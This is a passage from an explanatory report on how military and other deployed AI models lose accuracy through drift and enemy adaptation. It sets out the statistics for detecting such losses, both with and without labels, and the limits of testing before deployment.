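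Operators adapt as well, and their behaviour affects how well the whole system works. When Maven's staff first took its algorithms to Somalia, the software examined each video frame separately, so its marks on the screen flickered, and it marked far too much. In Manson's account to Hendrix, the analysts soon stopped using it. The programme then sent someone who understood their work, and the analysts began using the software again and adjusting how it displayed its results. Testing the algorithm alone would not have shown that they had stopped using it or started again. Operators can also become so used to a model being usually right that they stop checking its answers.

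A model can also influence the data its developers later use to retrain it. Suppose two valleys hide ten launchers each, and in the first month the drones happen to find six in one valley and four in the other. The planning software then divides the next month's flights between the valleys in the same proportion. If finds are proportional to flights, the drones find six and four again, and the figures seem to confirm a difference that does not exist. The labels can have a similar fault if analysts examine only the images in which the model reported something, because the launchers it missed never enter the new training set.

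Some systems keep learning while in use, which Kapusta and colleagues describe as internal drift. These systems' weights change, so a test result may no longer apply to the running model even if the world has stayed the same.

### Opponents who change on purpose

Weather may expose a model's weaknesses, but it does not look for them. Suppose it snows on one day in ten, and the enemy has learned that the army's drones see badly over snow. If snow affected the convoys only by chance, the model's accuracy would be 92.4%. If the enemy makes 80% of its movements on snowy days, accuracy on those movements is

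0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 60% = 67.2%

An opponent can choose to act in the conditions where a model performs worst, so its accuracy can fall even when the weather records show a normal winter. Average accuracy over the expected conditions is therefore a poor forecast of how the model will perform against such an opponent. Accuracy in the worst subgroup is a better guide, but even that assumes the opponent introduces nothing that was missing from the test set.

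An enemy can make a deployed model worse without access to the army's computers. The National Academies chapter points out that camouflage, concealment and deception can mislead a model through its sensors, and can also corrupt the images that developers collect to retrain it and correct drift. If the enemy parks plywood launchers where the drones fly and analysts label them as real, the next version of the model will learn from the decoys.

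The best recent evidence of such adaptation comes from Ukraine, though little of it comes from controlled tests. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it was more effective in large offensives, when armies move in the open. This is a manufacturer's estimate without published data, but it is unfavorable to the kind of product his company makes.

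Changes in tactics can defeat a system even if the targets look the same. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report from the Institute for the Study of War, explains that developers added machine vision to drones because of radio jamming. The operator picks a target, and the software keeps the drone on course if the link fails. The head of one Ukrainian manufacturer said that by the summer of 2024 Russian forces were jamming along the front line instead of near the target, and that drones had trouble keeping a connection after launch. In May 2025 another developer said that the cameras on small first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that the drones homed poorly on moving targets.

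These accounts suggest that many drones lost contact with their operators before they were close enough for the software to take over. Jamming left the camera images unchanged but increased the distance over which the model had to work alone, beyond what its camera allowed. Both armies put their effort into drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which lets the operator recognise targets. Stepanenko concluded in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

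Battlefield footage seldom shows why a model failed. Stepanenko describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The cause might have been deception, drift or an error the software would have made when it was first deployed.

### How large have the losses been?

To measure drift, researchers need to test the same model in the same setting on two or more dates. Many of the best-known figures instead come from comparing a model's results where it was developed with its results in a new setting. A loss of performance between settings can be just as dangerous, but a test in the new setting would have exposed it before deployment, whereas drift that happens after deployment can only be found after it occurs.

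Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, came closest to isolating the effect of a model's age. They took 32 data sets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, trained four standard types of model on past data, and measured the errors as the models aged. Quality declined in 91% of the combinations of model and data set, though this figure does not measure how much it declined. Different types of model aged differently on the same data, so the rate of change in the world does not by itself determine how long a model lasts. The models worked on tables of figures, so the result may not apply to image recognition.

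A US Air Force test, by contrast, involved a change in input data rather than ageing. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence implied 90% accuracy. The Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but Defense One describes a test.

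The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which seems like more than the "subtle tweak" Defense One describes. The published account doesn't show which change caused the drop in accuracy. The program's confidence stayed high when its accuracy collapsed, so operators who relied on low confidence to warn them of unfamiliar conditions would have received little or no warning.

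Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sells a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an independent test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the threshold examined, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

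This was mainly a poor fit between the model and the hospital, because the study did not find that the model had worked well there and then declined. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the same hospital later encountered drift and switched the alerts off in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the model was raising spurious alarms. A thorough local test in 2019 could have revealed the poor fit but not the later drift.

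The figures for Maven are harder to classify. Its developers trained the early algorithms largely on drone video from the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background mostly green. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks, including those with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

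Maven had never worked in Ukraine, so it did not get worse for the soldiers who first used it there. But the programme had begun in 2017, and its operating conditions had changed after deployment. A contract that promises to correct "drift" should therefore state whether it covers a move to a new region.

Weather still made a large difference in later Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and the Air Force Times repeats. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. This is a subgroup gap, not a decline over time, but it could halve the system's accuracy whenever the weather worsened. The comparison with human analysts is less certain. Manson reports that the programme struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline, and its staff argued that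 software could search far more territory than any analyst.

All these measurements are old, and the armed forces have published little to replace them. Manson's 2026 account of the Pacific gives no overall score. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and by 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still below what anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data.

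In Ukraine, more data did help. American staff collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, the companies that supplied the algorithms retrained them, and the detection scores began to recover. Bateman and Manson describe overnight retraining, but Manson told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts can be true if the training runs were quick and collecting suitable images was slow. The delay matters most at the start of a war, when an army has the fewest pictures of the enemy's equipment in the place where it is fighting.

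## Can drift be detected in time?

The army learned that its model's accuracy had dropped to 78% only because somebody checked a sample of January's images by hand. Calculating accuracy requires the correct answers, which engineers call labels. A weather service learns tomorrow whether today's forecast was right, and a bank usually learns within weeks which payments were fraudulent. An army may find out days later that a "launcher" was an ambulance, or never. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing labels among the barriers to monitoring.

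Engineers can track the error rate directly by paying people to label a sample. The labels are reliable but slow to collect. Engineers can instead look for indirect signs of trouble in the images and the model's outputs, which they can do almost immediately, though these signs can mislead.

### Counting errors

Suppose analysts label a random sample of the drones' images, and the army wants an alarm if accuracy falls from 94% to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one, the number of labelled images it needs is roughly

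n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 260 images, or 13 days' work if the analysts can label 20 a day. A fall from 94.2% to 92% would take about 960 images, or 48 days, to detect, while a fall to 78% would take about 20 images, or one day.

Declines within a subgroup take longer to detect. If the enemy's white nets cut accuracy over snow from 60% to 52%, the army needs about 235 labelled snow images to detect the drop. When only 5% of images show snow, a random sample would need about 4,700 images to include that many. Deliberately choosing more snow images requires far less labelling, but the analysts then have to weight the results correctly when they estimate overall accuracy.

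Operators' corrections are another source of labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, a study of a problem that concerns the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes a drift alarm based on how people interact with an object detector. Corrections take little effort to collect, but operators correct only the errors they notice, and they will rarely notice a truck that the model failed to mark.

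Someone also has to build a way to collect labels. *Overcoming Software Architecture Challenges for ML-Enabled Systems* (Ozkaya, 2021), a set of slides from the Pentagon-funded Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, advises designers to include components that detect degradation and return users' feedback as labels. If the drone's display has no button for marking an output as wrong, the army will have no corrections to count.

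### Comparing images without labels

Without labels, engineers can still check whether recent images resemble those from acceptance testing by comparing each new batch with a reference set. They usually compare a smaller set of values that the model computes from each image, such as confidence scores, rather than the raw pixels.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to make the comparison. For the vehicle model, it could work like this:

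1. Record the model's confidence for 500 reference images and for 100 images from this week.
2. For each level of confidence, calculate the share of images at or below it in each set.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Compare that gap with the largest one that chance would plausibly produce.

| Confidence at or below | Reference images | This week's images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
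| 0.5 | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
| 0.6 | 8% | 24% | 16 points |
| 0.7 | 15% | 36% | 21 points |
| 0.8 | 28% | 46% | 18 points |
| 0.9 | 55% | 64% | 9 points |

The largest gap is 0.21. If both sets came from the same conditions, chance would produce a gap above

1.36 × √((500 + 100) / (500 × 100)) ≈ 0.15

only about 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 30 new images instead of 100, the limit would be 0.26, and the same gap would pass unnoticed.

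Engineers often run the test on several numbers per image, such as the probability of each of ten classes. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten is run at the 0.5% level and its limit rises from 0.15 to 0.19.

Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of numbers at once, using a measure of how similar two images are:

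MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same conditions, the result should be close to zero. A program can estimate how large a value chance could produce by shuffling the images between the sets many times and recalculating the result each time. Another method trains a classifier to distinguish new images from reference images. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the sets are probably alike.

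The population stability index (PSI) is simpler. Engineers sort the data into categories and compare each category's share in the reference set, eᵢ, with its share now, aᵢ:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

*Monitoring data drift in deployed models*, a manual from the software company Qlik, recommends retraining or replacing the model when the index exceeds 0.25. This limit would be too high for the army. If the two categories are snow and no snow, and snow starts at 5% of images, the index reaches 0.25 only when snow appears in about 21% of them, and accuracy would by then be below 89%. Accuracy falls below the required 93% at 8.3% snow, when the index is only about 0.02.

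### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The army cannot tell from a difference between two sets of images how many trucks the model now misses. One method, average thresholded confidence, is meant to estimate accuracy directly. The model is known to be 94.2% accurate on the labelled test images, so the engineers find the confidence level that it exceeds on 94.2% of them. If that level is 0.48 and the model exceeds it on only 85% of this month's images, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

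The estimate is good only if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. The US Air Force's experimental targeting program kept reporting high confidence when its accuracy fell sharply, so this method would probably have missed the drop.

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a library of data-checking tools, describes both sides of this trade-off. If a change in lighting alters the pixels but doesn't lower the model's confidence, a monitor that tracks the images would raise an alarm, while one that tracks confidence would not. But the confidence monitor also misses any change that makes the model wrong without lowering its confidence.

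### What no unlabelled method can detect

Concept drift, where the correct answer for the same image changes, can be undetectable without labels. A monitor without labels calculates its alarm from the images, x, or from the model's outputs, which depend only on x while the weights are frozen. If the distribution of images, P(x), has not changed, the distribution of anything calculated from x has not changed either. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will therefore still raise an alarm in 1% of tests, whether the model's accuracy is 94% or 0%.

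The army's captured tanks are an example. If they look the same and drive in the same places after changing sides, the drones take the same pictures as before. The model keeps labelling the tanks "enemy" with high confidence, and comparing new images with old ones won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires a correct label, such as a soldier's report that the tank is friendly.

Detectors also often raise alarms about harmless changes. Large samples make this worse because a test with enough data can detect differences too small to matter. With 10,000 images in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit falls to 0.02. One of DataEval's detectors avoids this by treating any batch of more than 75 images as if it had 75, so it reacts only when the average of its warning signal shifts by about 0.2 standard deviations.

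### How well the detectors work in experiments

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made an early systematic comparison. They took two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, and altered them by adding noise, rotating and shifting pictures, or removing examples of one class. They then counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% level. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class probability from an ordinary classifier, with the Bonferroni correction. It detected these shares of the changes:

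| Size of the change | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Changes in the frequency of a class were among the hardest to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues removed examples of one class, the method detected the change in 7% of cases with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. An army would face this kind of change if its enemy quietly withdrew its vehicles. Changes that affected only 10% of the images were also hard to detect, and the researchers suggest looking for unusual individual images in such cases.

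Several of the detected changes did no harm. In one experiment, a classifier learned 100 objects from photographs of one side and then received photographs of the other. The drift test correctly reported a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even found a difference between the official training and test images of the handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Researchers had generally treated the two sets as interchangeable.

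To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, the researchers trained a classifier to pick out the new images least like the old ones, then checked the original model's accuracy on those. They needed to label only one image in every 100 to 1,000. The army might therefore have to label 10 to 100 images out of 10,000, a few days' work at most. The method depends on the images looking different, so it would not help with the captured tanks.

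In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) report a more recent comparison using aerial photographs. They trained three classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others with matching classes. On the harder collection, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for the smallest classifier and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the best one. They then tried detectors from three free software libraries.

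Detectors that scored one image at a time did poorly. For the smallest classifier on the harder collection, six of them rated a shifted image as more likely to be shifted than an ordinary one 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Set to catch 95% of the shifted images, they would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones. Detectors that compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally did better, especially with larger groups, though some needed far more images than others. The best detector depended on the classifier and the collection.

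The group results look better than an army should expect, for two reasons. Almansour and Tonguz scored the detectors on the share of shifted groups they flagged, so a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. Every image in those groups also came from the new collection, as if the drone had gone from summer to deep winter between two pictures, and a gradual change would be harder to detect.

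The choice of tool also depends on what the engineers want to know. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) compared three tools and found that one was better at detecting drift in general, while another was better at establishing when it began and how it affected accuracy, according to the summary in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025). Identifying which images have changed is even harder, and *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) reports that the usual statistical tests for this tend to fail on streams of images.

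### Two hundred drones and 48 false alarms

Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when tests are run often on many devices. If the army has 200 drones and tests each one every hour, it runs 4,800 tests a day and can expect 48 false alarms even if nothing has changed. Staff will soon stop investigating alarms if they check all 48 and find nothing.

Limiting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would cut false alarms to about one every two days, but it would also delay real alarms. To detect a fall from 94% to 90% in the labelled test, the army needs about 405 images at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 805 at 0.01%. At 20 labels a day, detection would take about 40 days instead of 20.

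Requiring several alarms in a row delays detection less. Suppose a drone has really drifted and each hourly test has an 80% chance of detecting it. On average, the first alarm comes after a little over an hour, and the third in a row comes after about five hours. If the tests were independent, a drone somewhere in the fleet would give three false alarms in a row only about once in 200 days. But the tests are not independent, because a harmless morning mist that sets off one will probably set off the next two. Rabanser and colleagues leave the strong correlation between successive images for later work.

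Comparing alarms across drones also helps. In a fleet of 200, chance produces about two false alarms an hour. Thirty alarms in one hour suggest that something has changed for the whole fleet, such as the weather. Repeated alarms from a single drone suggest a fault in that drone, perhaps a dirty lens.

These figures hold only if the detector has the false-alarm rate its designers claim. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) argues that many older methods for detecting change have flawed statistical guarantees. The army should therefore count the alarms its detector raises on several weeks of ordinary images before relying on it.

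### Rehearsing drift before deployment

Engineers can choose better alarm limits if they create the drift themselves. *Using Drift Planning to Improve Safety of Visual Navigation* (Hansen, Echeverria et al., 2025) describes Portend, the SEI's set of tools for doing this. Developers artificially alter test data and measure how the model's performance and various warning signals respond. They then set the alarm at the signal level where confidence in the model's output falls below what the system needs. After deployment, the monitor sends an alert when the signal crosses that level.

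Hansen and colleagues tested Portend in a simulation of a drone that works out its position from camera images. They report that the monitor, using a signal based on average thresholded confidence, detected when drift had pushed performance below the limit. This is encouraging, but a simulation cannot show how often the alarm would be right with a real camera in real weather.

The army could use the same approach for snow. It could add snow images to its test set until the model fails its requirement, which happens when 8.3% of the images show snow, and set its alarm there. Detecting a rise in snow from 5% to 8.3% takes about 320 independent images, at the same error rates as before. Detecting the resulting fall in accuracy, from 94.2% to 93%, would take about 2,500 images with every vehicle labelled. Monitoring snow is therefore much faster than monitoring accuracy, provided the system can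 recognise snow reliably.

However, developers have to know about the weakness first. They can add snow, blur and noise to their images, but they would not have simulated white nets before the enemy used them. An alarm tuned to snow would also not go off if the enemy began hiding trucks in barns.

The army knows about some changes without running any test, because it schedules camera updates and orders units north. The Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, in *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, calls for procedures to monitor the sources of drift, changes in the operational context, people's declining skills, and misuse. Requiring a new check of the model after every camera update could save days of waiting for a statistical alarm.

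### Monitoring language models

The language model in the data centre is harder to monitor than the vehicle detector because its answers are text. Many questions have more than one acceptable answer, and the wording can change from run to run even when nothing is wrong. Rao and colleagues note that evaluators often cannot reliably tell whether an output is right without a trustworthy set of correct answers. Some organisations use another language model as a judge, which is quick, but that model also makes errors, and its behaviour may change if a vendor updates it.

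Users' complaints are a poor substitute. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Reading the analysts' conversations would reveal more, but it raises problems of privacy and secrecy.

The army could instead send the model the same 300 questions with known answers every night. Because the questions never change, a lower score points to a change in the model or its servers. The nightly test would not detect a change in what the analysts ask, so the army would also have to compare their recent questions with older ones.

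Such a test can still miss a small fault. Anthropic's routing error at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. At that rate, two or three of 300 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers on average, and the model might have answered those correctly anyway. At the error's peak, when it affected 16% of requests, about 48 of the 300 would have gone to the wrong servers.

The NIST report collects the views of practitioners and researchers and does not test any monitoring method. Its most consistent finding is that they lack trusted guidelines on what to measure, how to measure it and what to do about an anomaly.

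### When the drone cannot call home

A drone with a few gigabytes of memory can store enough reference data for simple drift tests. A table with 20 levels of confidence takes less than 100 bytes. To compare images in more detail, the drone could store a list of 512 numbers for each of 10,000 reference images, which takes about 10 megabytes. The reference data has to be produced with the drone's own configuration. Conversion to 8 bits can lower a model's confidence, so a table made with the original model in the data centre could set off a false alarm on the first flight.

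The drone's processor limits it more than its memory does. In Almansour and Tonguz's tests, the single-image detectors took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, but they ran on a server's graphics processor, and the times exclude the model's own work. At 24 images a second, a drone has about 41 milliseconds for all its work on each image. Adding up confidence scores takes almost no computation, whereas methods that train a new classifier for every comparison belong in the data centre. Some software already supports monitoring confidence. DataEval's *How to detect uncertainty drift with a MAITE model* explains how to do this for models in file formats that engineers commonly use on small devices.

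Collecting enough independent images also takes time. The drone fills a group of 64 in under three seconds, but the images all show nearly the same scene. If it sees a new scene once a minute, it needs about an hour to collect 64 independent images.

A weak link can still carry a summary. Twenty counts, plus the time, drone ID and model version, fit into about 100 bytes, which a 1,000-bit-per-second link can send in less than a second. A two-megabyte photograph would take almost four and a half hours. The data centre can therefore track confidence across the whole fleet over a poor connection, but it cannot label images it has not received.

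Sometimes the drone must not transmit, because the enemy could locate it by its radio signal. It can still test itself against its stored reference and save a sample of images for analysts to label after it lands. The sample should be random, since saving only low-confidence images would understate the model's accuracy and leave out its high-confidence mistakes.

The drone can keep a fair sample of 100 images without knowing how long the flight will last. It saves the first 100 images. After that, it saves image number k with probability 100/k, replacing a randomly chosen stored image. Every image from the flight then has the same chance of being in the final sample, which takes up about 200 megabytes.

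Labels that arrive only after the drone lands come too late for that flight, though not for the next one. Drones that lose their link or never return were more likely to be flying through jamming, storms or enemy fire, where the model may also have done worst. An accuracy figure based only on the drones that report will therefore tend to be too high. Rao and colleagues record a workshop participant's question about how to monitor a system in a secure environment with no outside connection, but do not answer it. The army's data centre can at least record which drones have gone silent, and where, and treat their models' accuracy as unknown.

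## How much can testing before deployment show?

Monitoring deployed drones gives the army late and incomplete information, so it wants to learn as much as it can before the first flight. It worries most that the vehicle model will report an ambulance as a missile launcher. Its test team shows the model 299 ambulances, each in a different scene, and the model never makes this mistake. The model could still make it after deployment, but the test result puts an upper bound on how often it is likely to.

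### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the model makes the error in a proportion p of such scenes. It gets one scene right with probability 1 − p and, if the scenes are independent, n scenes in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team chooses a small probability α, usually 5%, and works out how many scenes it needs before a perfect score would be that unlikely:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

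| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small p, showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below p takes about 3/p test cases with no errors. When p is 1%, a model with an error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model's error rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

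The rule rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 scenes without a mistake, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. If the team tests 473 scenes, it can allow one error, which raises the second model's chance of passing to 92%. The team has to choose the test size and the number of allowed errors before the test, because extending the test after every error until the model passes raises the risk of accepting a bad model above 5%.

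### Rates that testing cannot reach

The most often quoted target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. To support the target at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, equivalent to one aircraft flying continuously for 342,000 years.

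*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with ten thousand copies running at the same time, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

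Finding and repairing faults does not shorten testing enough, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first and the rest are increasingly hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free trials has to start again. This is a bigger problem for a learned component, because retraining may change every weight.

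What the team believed before the test matters more at these levels than the test does. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the system will run for another 1,000 hours without one. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds on a million hours without failure must more or less believe the system can run that long before testing begins.

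A supplier's record could in principle justify such a belief, but it is weaker evidence than suppliers tend to suppose. If a development method has succeeded in all n projects that used it, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the army should allow for a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh model fails to meet its requirement. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh project resembles the first ten.

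The army also cannot show that two models will both fail only once in a million scenes by testing each to a 0.1% error rate and multiplying the figures. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written independently tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose all the errors of both models fall in the 1% of scenes with heavy fog, where each model independently fails one time in ten. Each has an overall error rate of 0.1%, but both fail in 0.01% of scenes, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplication.

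*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, while acknowledging elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing is still useful to an army despite Butler and Finelli's result, since it can demonstrate error rates of 1% or even 0.1%, but a successful test campaign is not evidence that a system is as safe as an airliner.

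### What variation, bias and drift do to the count

The 299 scenes support an error rate below 1% only if they are independent and the team drew them at random from the conditions in which the drone will fly. The error rate must also stay the same in service, and somebody must know the right answer for each scene.

When a model's output varies between runs, testing each scene once still supports the claim that its average error rate is below 1%, because the average includes variation between both scenes and runs. It does not show that the model is reliable on any particular scene. A model that misidentifies one particular ambulance in one run out of 20 will pass a single run on that image 95% of the time. Showing that its error rate on that image is below 1% would take 299 runs. For the language model in the data centre, the team should do these repeated runs under realistic server loads,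 since batching can change the answers.

However, running a scene again does not count as testing a new one. Suppose the team has only 30 ambulance scenes and runs each ten times without an error. If the model always gives the same output for the same scene, the 300 passes count as 30 trials and rule out only error rates above 9.5%.

Testing for bias requires a separate count of trials for each subgroup. If 5% of the 299 scenes show snow, the perfect score includes only about 15 snow scenes, too few to rule out an error rate of 18% over snow. A random sample would need nearly 6,000 scenes to include 299 with snow. Running 299 trials for each of the 240 combinations of season, terrain, light, sensor and vehicle would take 71,760 trials. To be 95% confident that all 240 error rates are below 1% at once, the army would need 844 trials for each combination under the Bonferroni correction, or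 about 200,000 in all.

Drift makes a test result invalid, often without anyone noticing when. A perfect score from September applies to that month's mix of conditions, but half the drone's scenes in January show snow. Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure rate and add that a changing one would require more testing, because engineers would have to measure it at each point in time. Conditions can also change before a long test ends. If the drone meets a new scene once a minute, 29,956 scenes take about 500 hours of flying. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data.

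### More runs or more inputs?

A team testing the language model can spend its time on new questions or on asking the same questions again. Let n be the number of questions, drawn at random, and k the number of times the team runs each one. Some of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions (σ²_between) and some from differences between runs of the same question (σ²_within). The variance of the mean score is

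σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (nk)

Adding questions shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second. If the team can collect a fixed total of N = nk answers, the second term is σ²_within / N however the team divides them between questions and runs, so the division affects only the first term, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Suppose the model always answers 80% of questions correctly, always gets 10% wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 10%. Its true score is 85%, σ²_between is 0.1025 and σ²_within is 0.025. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a test's score and the true one, is then:

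| Test | Answers to produce | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 3.6 points |
| 100 questions, ten times each | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

Running the 100 questions a million times would leave the error at 3.2 points. The team would know almost exactly how well the model does on those 100 questions, but little more than before about how it would do on the next analyst's question.

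Repeats are still worthwhile if new questions are expensive. The best number of runs per question is the square root of (cost of a new question / cost of a run) × (σ²_within / σ²_between). If writing and checking a question costs 100 times as much as running it, this gives about five runs. Five runs lower the variance of the mean score by only about 12% compared with spending the same money on more questions run once. The stronger reason for repeats is to find which questions get unstable answers, which the mean score does not show.

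### Looking for the failures a sample misses

Random sampling measures average performance well but finds rare failures slowly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore advises test teams to assess average and worst-case performance separately, using different methods.

To estimate average performance, engineers can often use conventional designed experiments, in which they test selected combinations of conditions and interpolate between them. This works for aircraft because their behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where a learned component's behaviour will change abruptly, and these changes may be scattered across the whole range of conditions rather than found at its edges. Designed experiments therefore tend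 to make such a component look more predictable than it is.

Coverage of the operating conditions has the same weakness. The army can cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with night, by testing as few as 20 of its 240 combinations. Those tests would quickly expose a model that fails whenever it is snowy and dark, but could miss one that fails only on launchers in snow at night. One image per combination is also enough to count as coverage, yet it gives almost no information about error rates.

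Adversarial testing uses the result of each test to choose the next. A search program might change the light on an ambulance, check the model's confidence that the ambulance is a launcher, keep the changes that raise that confidence and repeat the process. Such a search can find in an afternoon a failure that random sampling would find once in 100,000 scenes. But ten failures in 1,000 attempts do not mean a 1% error rate, because the program selects scenes that are likely to cause failures. Somebody has to judge how often such scenes would arise, or whether an enemy could arrange them. Even if the search finds no failures, a better search might find some.

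Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's answers to related inputs are consistent with each other, so it needs no labels. If testers rotate an aerial photograph by 90 degrees, the model's count of launchers should stay the same, and if they erase one launcher, the count should fall by one. These checks detect only inconsistency, so a model that mistakes every ambulance for a launcher from every angle will pass.

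The Department of Defense suggests exposing shortcuts by altering or removing parts of the input to see which ones drive the output. If the army's model stops recognising trucks when the team recolours the soil around them, its score over one valley will not hold for the next.

Simulation can supply scenes that are too dangerous, rare or expensive to stage. A million simulated scenes without an error would rule out error rates above about three in a million, but only inside the simulator. A learned component may depend on details that its developers never thought to simulate, such as how a particular camera blurs images. The highest-fidelity simulations run the system's actual software on the intended processors with realistic sensor data, which is costly and may require rights to the software that the army has not bought. The guidebook quotes advice from the Defense Science Board, a panel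 of Pentagon advisers, to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then fly real tests of the difficult ones to see whether the behaviour matches. Agreement in those tests is reassuring, but it cannot validate the simulator for conditions without live data, where the model may behave quite differently.

These methods can be combined in a sensible order. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, slides presenting the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) suggest using simulation to plan live tests so that each one yields more information, and mathematical proof to rule out some classes of problem so that nobody has to test for them. They also announce a second edition of the guidebook with more on generative AI. The first edition describes the testing of generative models as still in its infancy, so it is more useful for testing the army's vehicle detector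 than for testing the language model the army's analysts use.

### Proofs about a network

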